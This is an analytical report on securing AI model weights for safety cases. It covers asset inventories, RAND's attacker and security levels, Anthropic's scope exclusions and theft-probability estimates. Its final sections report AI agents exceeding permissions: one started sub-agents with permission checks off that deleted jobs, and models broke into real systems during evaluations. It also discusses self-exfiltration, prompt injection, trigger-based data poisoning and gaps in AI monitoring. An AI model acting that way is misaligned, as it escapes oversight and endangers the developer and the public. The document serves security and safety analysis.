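If the hypothetical developer serves its customers with 10,000 of the 141 GB chips and each copy needs 16, it has 625 copies running at once. With this many, a useful list names each kind of location, who runs it and which versions it holds, rather than each copy.

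The EU's code includes a similar requirement. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, developers must keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store the parameters of unreleased models. They must also prevent copying to unmanaged devices and protect the parameters in transport and temporary storage. Under the code, protection continues until the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them, so it also covers old backups.

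Anthropic's February inventory shows how widely one company's models can spread. It has eight rows:

| Models | Where they are in use |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (one row each) | Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and Anthropic's own service |
| Older commercial models | The same four |
| Claude Gov, adapted for national security work | Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds |
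| Other fine-tuned models | Anthropic's own service and Amazon's cloud |
| Internal models for research and narrow tasks | Inside Anthropic only |
| Small models for tasks such as detecting misuse | Various |

Anthropic compiled the inventory mainly to assess whether its models might act on dangerous goals, and it is less useful for judging the risk of theft. It lists the services through which people reach each model, but the model's files may be stored elsewhere. It has no rows for training clusters or backups, and a single row covers all the internal models, including the reduced-refusal variants. Anthropic notes which commercial models need its stronger protections, but not which internal ones do.

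Claude Gov combines two of the difficulties. Anthropic trained it to refuse less in classified settings and found that it cooperated significantly more often with what would ordinarily count as misuse, in some cases beyond what the company had intended. It also runs on networks where Anthropic does not currently monitor use. All users hold at least a Secret clearance, and the networks are accredited, so these copies may be better guarded than any others, but Anthropic would need evidence from the networks' operators to show this.

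Cloud partners raise the same problem on a larger scale. The blogger writes that Anthropic expects weight security to become harder partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity. A developer that has inspected only its own data centre has no evidence about the other places where a thief could get the same file.

Outside evaluators usually hold no copy of a model because they need only access to it. If the developer gives an evaluator the weights, for example to test how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards, the security claim must also cover that evaluator's servers.

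The least protected copies are probably the ones researchers use. Production servers run a fixed version whose files few people need to touch, whereas research involves loading, altering and copying the files. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected companies to reduce this. RAND's 2024 benchmark for its second security level already required developers to keep weights only on servers. Anthropic uses technical controls to stop anyone writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, and allows only approved company devices to log in to systems that contain them. Controls like these make the list of copies more believable, because they limit where an unrecorded copy could be.

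### When stolen methods are as bad as stolen weights

A thief might instead take the knowledge of how to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 20 July 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. A company cannot isolate an insight on a set of servers, as it can its weights, because the insight may be in the code, a design document, a chat thread and the heads of everyone who worked on it. Some insights are so compact that they could leak through an overheard phone call.

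Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain insights without permission, in nine categories. Most come from RAND's earlier work on weights. Six are new, including getting people to reveal information in conversation, exploiting what former employees know, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Twenty experts consulted for the report rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs. These vectors, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

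The report then sets out five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to stop the matching class of attacker on RAND's scale. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions on important devices |
| ISL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
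| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments for information; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Encryption that separates compartments; strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated, hardened facilities; no remote work on insights; living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights need protection. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. Whether a safety case can tolerate that difference depends on what a thief could do with the insights, so the inclusion test applies here too.

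Stolen weights give the thief a working model, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. If the hypothetical model cost $300 million to train and a stolen method cut that to a tenth, the thief would still need $30 million. The method therefore fails the test for a thief with $1 million. A state could afford the training, and if it stole the method, the safety argument might fail as surely as if it had stolen the weights, though it would fail later.

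Methods for improving a finished model need more attention because they are relatively cheap to apply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use them to strengthen publicly available models. Suppose the best open-weight model has most of the necessary biological knowledge and lacks only the inexpensive final training that makes the developer's closed model useful to a novice. A thief who stole the recipe for that training could download the open-weight model and apply the recipe to it. The developer can check for this by giving a team the recipe, the open-weight model and $1 million, then running its usual capability tests on the model the team produces.

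A stolen method also loses its advantage over time. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so competitors may soon find an equivalent method themselves. A safety case that the developer renews every six months can ignore a method that would take a thief two years to exploit. The developer should leave methods out of the claim about weights and state a separate assumption that nobody could use stolen methods to build an equivalent model before the safety case expires.

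### Access without possession

Someone who doesn't have the weights can also use a model without its safeguards. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, companies that supply people to write and rate training examples, had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work. One of them, Mythos Preview, was then among Anthropic's most capable models and ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests.

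The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, and that Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of those weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no weights and reached no customer data. thezvi (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026) notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that use for biological weapons is unlikely, and would worry most that someone had collected the outputs to train another model.

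Anthropic could end the access and review what the contractors had done, which it could not do after a theft. But for those weeks, classifiers did not check every request, even though the weights remained secure. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that only an approved group can reach the model without going through the safeguards.

That claim also needs an inventory of the routes to the model. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its February report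 did not consider these platforms as a source of risk, and the report's inventory does not include them.

Evaluators are another such route, because they often need a model with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models running without cyber safeguards reached the internet through a misconfigured third-party test environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems. These incidents didn't require the evaluators to hold the weights.

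### An asset table for the hypothetical developer

The hypothetical developer serves customers from its own data centre and through one cloud partner. It also supplies a government with a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, which the government runs on a classified network. The table applies the inclusion test with the $1 million budget. The sizes of the adapters, the small model and the classifiers are invented. A table for real use would also record who is responsible for each row and when they last checked it.

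| Item | Size | Where copies sit | Passes the test? | Where the safety case deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 2 TB | Own servers, cloud partner, backups | Yes | Weight-security claim |
| Base model | 2 TB | Training cluster, backups | Yes | Weight-security claim |
| Reduced-refusal version for testing | 2 TB | Research servers | Yes, with no retraining | Weight-security claim |
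| Government version | 2 TB | Classified network, own backups | Yes | Weight-security claim, with evidence from the network's operator |
| Late checkpoints | 2 TB each | Training cluster, backups | Yes | Weight-security claim |
| Early checkpoints | 2 TB each | Training cluster, backups | No, if fine-tuned copies fail the capability tests | Left out, with the test results on file |
| Next model, still in training | 2 TB or more | Training cluster | Assume yes until tested | Weight-security claim |
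| Compressed copy | 500 GB | Own servers, cloud partner | Yes | Weight-security claim |
| Partial copies | Any | Individual servers, temporary storage | Assume yes until repair attempts fail | Weight-security claim, counting pieces together |
| Adapters, including customer fine-tunes | 2 GB each | Research servers, cloud partner | Only with the main weights | Listed beside the model they modify |
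| Small model trained on the large one's outputs | 60 GB | Own servers, some staff machines | Assume yes until tested | Weight-security claim; remove from staff machines |
| Classifiers | 20 GB | Own servers, cloud partner | No | Claim about how well the safeguards work |
| Dangerous answers from testing | Small | Research servers, evaluators | In part | Separate data-security claim |
| Training methods | Small | Code, documents, staff | Only cheap methods that work on open-weight models | Separate assumption about stolen methods |
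| Keys that bypass the classifiers | Tiny | Staff, evaluators, labelling vendors | Yes, until the developer cancels them | Separate claim about access |

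## Choosing which attackers the claim must exclude

Once the developer knows which files to protect, it has to decide which attackers to protect them from. No set of security measures stops everyone, and measures that stop a hobbyist may barely slow down a foreign intelligence agency. The developer has to name the attackers in its security claim, because nobody can check the claim otherwise.

Developers often use a scale that RAND (2024) drew up after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The scale covers five classes of attacker, the ways they might access the weights, and five levels of protection.

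### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities (OC). Each describes the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
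| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3, outsiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists |
| OC3, insiders | Often one | Varies | Much less | Significant access to sensitive systems | A disgruntled senior researcher |
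| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and a state's help, such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

Each class describes an operation, so the same country can fall into more than one class. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few OC5 operations. To place a state on the scale, a developer has to estimate how much that state would want this particular model.

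The budgets can also mislead, because states develop hacking tools once and use them many times. One more operation then costs them far less than starting from scratch. RAND therefore warns against assuming that no state would use a way of breaking into the Chrome browser on a single target just because it costs $500,000 to develop.

OC3 is awkward because it combines criminal gangs with employees. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures for each only partly overlap. A developer that can stop the gangs but not the employees has therefore covered only part of OC3.

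### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors that can bring an attacker closer to the weights. Most have real-world precedents. RAND included the rest because experts considered them likely or knew of cases that were never made public.

| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws that already have a fix; known flaws without a complete fix; individual zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about); a large supply of zero-days |
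| Compromising credentials (4) | Deceiving staff; cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; extending access already gained |
| Undermining access control (4) | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; bugs in the access software; secrets that defeat a protocol |
| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Configuration mistakes; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways to log in |
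| AI-specific attacks (5) | Existing flaws in machine-learning software; flaws planted in it; prompts that make a system run code; model extraction; distillation |
| Difficult access to data or networks (3) | Reaching networks cut off from the internet; side channels, such as electromagnetic leakage; wiretaps and eavesdropping |
| Physical access (7) | Direct access to sensitive systems; planted devices; access to devices kept elsewhere; evading entry controls; defeating protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
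| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors who hold information |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery or willing cooperation; extortion; getting a spy hired; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation itself approved |

Some of the 38 attack vectors are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Others are practical only for states. According to the experts' ratings, eight are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

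Good protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. If the hypothetical developer has excellent software security but keeps an old backup on a poorly guarded server, a thief can take the backup. A claim that covers OC3 must address every vector an OC3 attacker could use, and a reviewer can check the list of vectors for gaps.

In model extraction, an attacker works out the weights from the model's responses, and in distillation, the attacker trains an imitation on those responses. Neither attack involves stealing a file. A developer that follows the previous section's asset list and handles imitation elsewhere in its safety case should say so when it cites RAND's list.

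### Five levels of protection

Like the insight levels described earlier, RAND's security levels (SL) for weights are cumulative and matched to the attacker classes. RAND also specifies how many independent layers of security the top three levels need, so that an attacker who defeats one layer still faces another.

| Level | What it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
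| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
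| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Limits on output built into hardware, encryption of weights during use, no personal devices near the machines | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access | 8 |

RAND's definitions of its security levels are weaker than the labels suggest. An SL4 system can "likely" stop "most" standard operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. A safety case that cites these levels to claim "states cannot steal our weights" is more certain than the definitions justify.

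"We are at SL3" can mean that the developer has implemented RAND's list of measures for SL3, or that it can probably stop an OC3 attacker. RAND defines the levels in the second sense and offers the lists as benchmarks, which a company should adapt to its own systems. Only the second sense supports a safety argument, so the claim should name the attackers as well as the level.

### Matching the harm to the attacker

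RAND doesn't say which level a given model needs. The developer can work that out from its safety case:

1. Name the harm that the safety case is about.
2. List everyone who would cause that harm if they had the weights.
3. Add anyone who could steal the weights and then leak, sell or lose them.
4. Find the most capable attacker on the combined list, judged by the effort they would make to get this model.
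5. Read off the matching security level.

The third step is easy to forget, and for some harms it decides the answer.

If the concern is novices making biological weapons, a developer that skipped the third step would choose SL1, because novices are at OC1. That would be too low, because novices could buy copies from a criminal group that stole the weights, or download them after an angry employee posted them online.

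A state might also steal the model for its own purposes and then fail to keep it secret. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries according to RAND, used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost. The agency had strong reasons to guard that tool. A state that held a stolen model would have the same problem, and more people would need to use the model. If the most capable plausible theft is a standard state operation, the required level is SL4, even though the people the safety case is concerned with could not carry out a break-in themselves.

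The developer can still argue for leaving states out of the claim. It could show that the most capable states already have comparable models and so have little reason to steal this one. Or it could argue that a state's copy probably wouldn't leak before freely available models caught up, after which a leak would add little risk. Each argument needs its own evidence, and the second depends on how well a foreign government keeps secrets.

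**Cyberattacks.** Crime syndicates would use a stolen model for extortion, and state groups would use it for espionage and sabotage. The attackers to exclude therefore include OC4 before the developer considers leaks, so the claim requires SL4. Even a safety case limited to criminal extortion may need more than SL3, because a state could steal the model and pass it to criminals it tolerates. The thief could also use the stolen model to break into the developer's systems again and take its successor.

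If the harm is military use by a state, the thief and the user are the same, so leaks hardly matter. The required security level depends on how much the model is worth to the state. If it would noticeably speed up weapons development, the state may make the theft a top priority, which would make it an OC5 attacker and require SL5. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, and it warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services operate against companies at home. The developer should therefore consider its own government as a possible attacker too.

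Loss of control can happen without a malicious user. A rival company or state laboratory might run a stolen model without adequate monitoring, or make it more dangerous through further training, while believing it was under control. A model capable enough to make this a serious worry would also be an obvious target for the strongest states, so the required security level is SL5. The model could also steal its own weights, and RAND's scale has no attacker class for that.

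| Harm | Who would cause it | Who might steal and spread the weights | Most capable attacker | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice biological weapons | Novices | Criminals, insiders, states | OC4 | SL4 |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals, state groups | The same, and insiders | OC4 | SL4 |
| Military use | A hostile state | Hardly matters | OC5 | SL5 |
| Loss of control | Anyone running the model carelessly, or the model itself | Criminals, insiders, states | OC5, plus the model | SL5, plus a separate claim about the model |

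These answers assume a leading model with a clear advantage over anything available for free. Few states would bother to steal a model that is only slightly better than one they could download for free, so the required security level in that case could be SL3 or lower.

### Which attackers Anthropic covers

Anthropic has published more detail about its attacker scope than most developers. Its stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, applies to models that could meaningfully help people make chemical or biological weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that ASL-3 protects weights against most attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It leaves out:

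- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new attack methods or by recruiting an insider;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks using zero-days;
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights.

A footnote defines "sophisticated" by access, although the word suggests skill. It covers any insider who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who can file such a request is therefore out of scope. The insiders who remain in scope would have to break in, and they are presumably the least likely to succeed.

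By RAND's definitions, this falls short of SL3, because OC3 includes insiders as senior as a leading member of the research team. Anthropic doesn't claim in the report to meet SL3, but a reader who sees "corporate espionage" and "cybercriminal groups" in the list could easily assume it does.

Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3.

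The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons. First, the biological risk in question requires large numbers of people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Second, only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal the weights, so employees don't change the risk much.

The first reason holds as long as jailbreaks are the easier route. As classifiers improve, theft will account for more of the remaining risk. Anthropic appears to accept this. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes other routes, for example with stricter customer checks and defences against distillation. The second reason is weaker because it is based on the number of people who could steal the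 weights, not the number who could then use them. If one employee published the weights, everyone would have access to an unguarded model.

The August report has the same main exclusions. In it, Anthropic also says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. It expects stopping them to get harder because AI is improving attackers' capabilities faster than companies are improving their defences.

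### What Anthropic recommends for everyone

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, in force since July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The policy matches harms to attackers much as the procedure above does, but has no explicit step for copies that spread.

| What the model can do | Attackers that the safety argument should cover | Security recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
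|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve ASL-3 |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-funded teams | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Any team, including those backed by leading states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Roughly SL4 | Research on security against the best-resourced attackers; monitoring of all critical AI development |

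In the first row, the recommended argument is that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, including by using stolen weights. Read literally, this covers weights that a state steals and then loses. Precautions against opportunistic theft would not stop the state, so the recommended security looks too weak to support the argument.

The third row has a similar problem. The argument should cover teams backed by leading states, but the recommended level is SL4. By RAND's definition, SL4 stops most of those states' standard operations but not their top-priority ones, and a model that could automate AI research would surely be a top-priority target. Anthropic adds that the requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. SL4 could therefore be enough if the leading states joined such a regime,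 but none exists yet.

Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

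The timing is also tight. Anthropic says in its public safety roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its target for a broad improvement in security is July 1, 2027.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and checkpoints saved late in it need protection too, so it makes sense to improve security before it begins.

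### Other developers and the EU

Other large developers' 2025 policies described security in several different ways. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used RAND's levels and recommended SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The SL2 recommendation is two levels below what the matching procedure gives, mainly because the procedure counts states that steal a model and let it spread.

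In August 2025, xAI stated that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. This scope is clear and broad. It would include crime syndicates, and it makes no exception for the ten or so groups that Anthropic leaves out. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed security controls for highly capable models but did not name the attackers they should stop. Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to prevent theft of its most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, wording that leaves unclear which attackers Meta expected to stop.

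The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to state a "security goal" that specifies which attackers their measures should protect against. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal must take account of the models' current and likely future capabilities, but the code doesn't set a security level. The code mainly helps a safety case by making the developer write the attackers down, so a reviewer can compare them with the people who would cause the harm.

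If the claim must cover insiders, it is hard to justify excluding everyone with access to the weights. A developer could reply that it still covers other insiders, but they have the least opportunity to steal the weights.

### Whether a cloud partner can be a corporate spy

Even when the scope names a type of attacker, it can be hard to decide who that includes. Anthropic says it protects against corporate espionage, and its models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI models. Critics have argued that the commitment must therefore cover these companies' staff, some of whom control the machines that hold the weights, and that Anthropic probably can't stop them.

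Someone at Anthropic replied in a public discussion that the scope includes partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. This person had the impression that Anthropic is highly protected against such employees, but did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' security. They also said that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

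This settles part of the disagreement, but it leaves open how to treat a partner's employee who does have authorised access, or a partner's executive who could order someone to grant it. The employee would probably be out of scope under the footnote about insiders. The executive's case looks a lot like corporate espionage.

Confidential computing would help with both. It keeps data encrypted while the chips process it, so the owner of a machine can't simply read the weights from its memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Until a developer can show that it works on the chips that serve its model, the attacker scope should list cloud staff separately, along with the kind of access they have.

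### Is protection from states a realistic demand?

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, and other critics argue that even SL3 to SL4 would be too low for powerful AI. Anthropic holds that no single company can currently protect its model weights from the strongest states. Both can be right, since safety may require more security than a company can achieve.

RAND largely supports the claim about feasibility. It concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Ordinary commercial products cannot defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built SL5 facilities with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, but this design limits connectivity and keeps the software fixed.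 A separate SL5 Standard is meant to set out detailed requirements for the level.

The experts disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some said weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

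Anthropic has tested part of the more ambitious approach. In May 2026, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not given physical security the same attention. This suggests that isolation is more feasible than the company first thought, but a prototype without matching physical security is far short of SL5.

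Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has argued against fatalism about security, and the scarcity of OC5 operations supports his view. To steal weights from a developer at SL4, a state would probably have to make them one of its few top priorities, ahead of targets such as other companies and foreign governments. Many states couldn't mount such an operation. SL4 is therefore worth having even if it would fail against the most determined attacker.

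In a safety case, making theft less likely is different from excluding it. If a developer can't stop states from stealing the weights, it has to accept that chance of theft as part of the remaining risk. A stolen copy is just as dangerous if no competitor could have stopped the theft either, though that may be a reason not to blame the developer.

The hypothetical developer, whose safety case is about novices and biological weapons, might write its scope like this:

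> We protect the weights against outsiders up to OC3 and against all our staff, including those with approved access. We also protect them against employees of our cloud partner who have physical access to the machines but no approved access to the weights. We do not claim to stop state operations at OC4 or OC5, or cloud staff with approved access. Our risk estimate includes theft by these groups and the chance that novices obtain the stolen copies.

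This claim is less reassuring than "our weights are secure", but a reviewer can check each part of it and see that the developer has not reached SL4, the level the matching procedure gave.

### AI agents as insiders

RAND's insiders are people, but by 2026 AI developers also have many AI agents working inside their networks, writing code and running experiments with credentials from staff. These agents may be able to reach systems that no outsider can. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model that is very good at hacking, so AI agents don't fit RAND's description of an insider as someone with far less expertise and fewer resources than a criminal gang.

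An agent could help remove the weights in several ways. It could act on its own goals, which is the self-exfiltration risk considered in control arguments. An outsider could take it over through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an attacker could poison a model's training data so that the model later collects or sends out secrets when triggered. An agent could also make a mistake, such as copying files to an unprotected server to finish a task.

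Agents have already exceeded their permissions. The blog post on Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no records to confirm this. No monitoring covered these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared, whereas nothing would have disappeared if the agent had copied a file.

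In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also took unauthorised actions on the company's own research computers. thezvi notes that a review prompted by events at OpenAI led Anthropic to discover that its models had committed break-ins during outside evaluations. thezvi is unconvinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out.

Monitoring of agents has improved but remains partial. In February, an AI supervisor checked at least 10 per cent of the Anthropic coding agent's edits and commands for more than 90 per cent of employees. It caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks. Most users let the agent change code without asking, and even simple attempts to make a command look relevant could fool people who did review its commands. By August, coverage ranged from 100 per cent for some kinds of internal traffic to 0.02 per cent for others. An outside tester who spent three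 weeks attacking the system had found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

These gaps matter especially when a safety case uses the model's good behaviour to support its security claim. The argument can then become circular:

1. The model is safe to offer because nobody outside the company has the weights.
2. Nobody outside has them partly because the agents that could reach them won't copy them out.
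3. The agents won't do so because alignment tests show that the model behaves well.
4. The test results still apply because nobody has stolen or tampered with the weights.

The fourth claim depends on the second, so the argument is circular. This can be hard to notice because a different team usually writes each part. The security team cites the alignment tests, and the alignment team lists secure weights as an assumption, as Balesni and colleagues say it must.

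Anthropic's risk report for Mythos Preview lists weight security among the interventions that block harmful actions. An argument about misalignment can rely on weight security in this way without being circular if the protection works whatever the model is trying to do. A hardware-enforced limit on outgoing data meets that condition, as does a rule that a person must approve each access request. An AI monitor that is a copy of the model it watches does not, because both copies could have the same bad goal. This condition will matter more as developers hand security work to AI. Anthropic, for example, plans to use AI to analyse records of all its critical development work for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

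To break the circle, the developer can go through its security measures and ask whether each would still work if the model used all its current permissions to defeat it. Measures that pass can support the safety case without any help from the alignment tests. If they are strong enough together, the hypothetical developer can add a sentence to its scope:

> We also protect the weights against our own model, on the assumption that it is trying to copy them out.

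To support that sentence, the developer could build a replica of its network with a dummy file in place of the weights, give the model the same permissions its agents have in the real network, and instruct it to get the file out. The test should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse such instructions, because a refusal would leave the network's security untested.

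## Estimating the probability of theft

Even a careful statement of which attackers a developer claims to stop doesn't establish how likely theft is. Estimating that probability shows whether the claim is believable and how much risk remains from all other attackers. The developer can work through the possible attacks, count past thefts, look at similar targets or ask experts. None of these methods is accurate, but they go wrong for different reasons, so it makes sense to use several.

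### Defining the quantity

The theft probability is the chance that an outsider obtains a usable copy of the weights within a stated period. An employee who takes a copy for their own purposes counts as an outsider. The asset list defines which files to consider, and the attacker scope defines which attackers. The period should run until the next review of the safety case. A copy is usable if the thief could extract the dangerous capability from it with the resources stated in the inclusion test. A compressed copy normally counts, but an encrypted file without its key does not.

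Suppose the hypothetical developer estimates a 2 per cent chance that outsiders up to OC3 will steal a working copy of the released model from the developer's own servers within a year. The table changes one part of this definition of theft at a time. The figures are invented, and the calculations treat the different thefts as independent.

| Change to the definition | Theft probability |
|---|---|
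| None | 2% |
| Three years instead of one | 6% |
| Add the cloud partner's copies, also at 2% a year | 4% |
| Add the developer's own staff, at 3% a year | 5% |
| Add state operations, at 10% a year | 12% |
| Count encrypted files without keys, if thieves get these as often as working copies | 4% |

The estimated probability of theft is 37 per cent when it includes theft by staff and states and covers the three-year period. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the company could report 2 per cent and 37 per cent because they counted different attackers and periods, and a reader who saw only the numbers would think they disagreed.

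The definition also has to specify whether an imitation trained on the model's answers (distillation) counts. In April, Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee about three Chinese firms that had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. If such imitations counted as usable copies, the probability of theft for a popular model would be close to 100 per cent. The developer should estimate the probability of distillation separately, because protecting the weight files better would not reduce it.

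### Working through attack paths

RAND's 2024 report rates 38 attack vectors for each class of attacker. Its researchers drafted scores with the experts they interviewed, asked for corrections and then held workshops for the experts to discuss the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The final scores are RAND's judgement of where expert opinion centred. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when documented cases showed otherwise.

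A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success. A 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, a 3 means 40 to 60, a 4 means 60 to 80, and a 5 means more than 80. The table gives RAND's scores for 14 vectors, including at least one from each of RAND's nine categories. The last row covers all 38 vectors.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
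| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extending access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bugs in the access software | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching networks cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Planted devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
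| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Outside code | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery or willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Vectors scored 4 or 5, out of 38** | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

These scores are too high to use as chances of theft from a well-defended developer. RAND assumed a target with only basic security, equivalent to SL1, and counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. If the hypothetical developer treated each of the 13 strong OC3 vectors as an independent 60 per cent chance of theft, it would conclude that a crime syndicate was 99.999 per cent certain to succeed.

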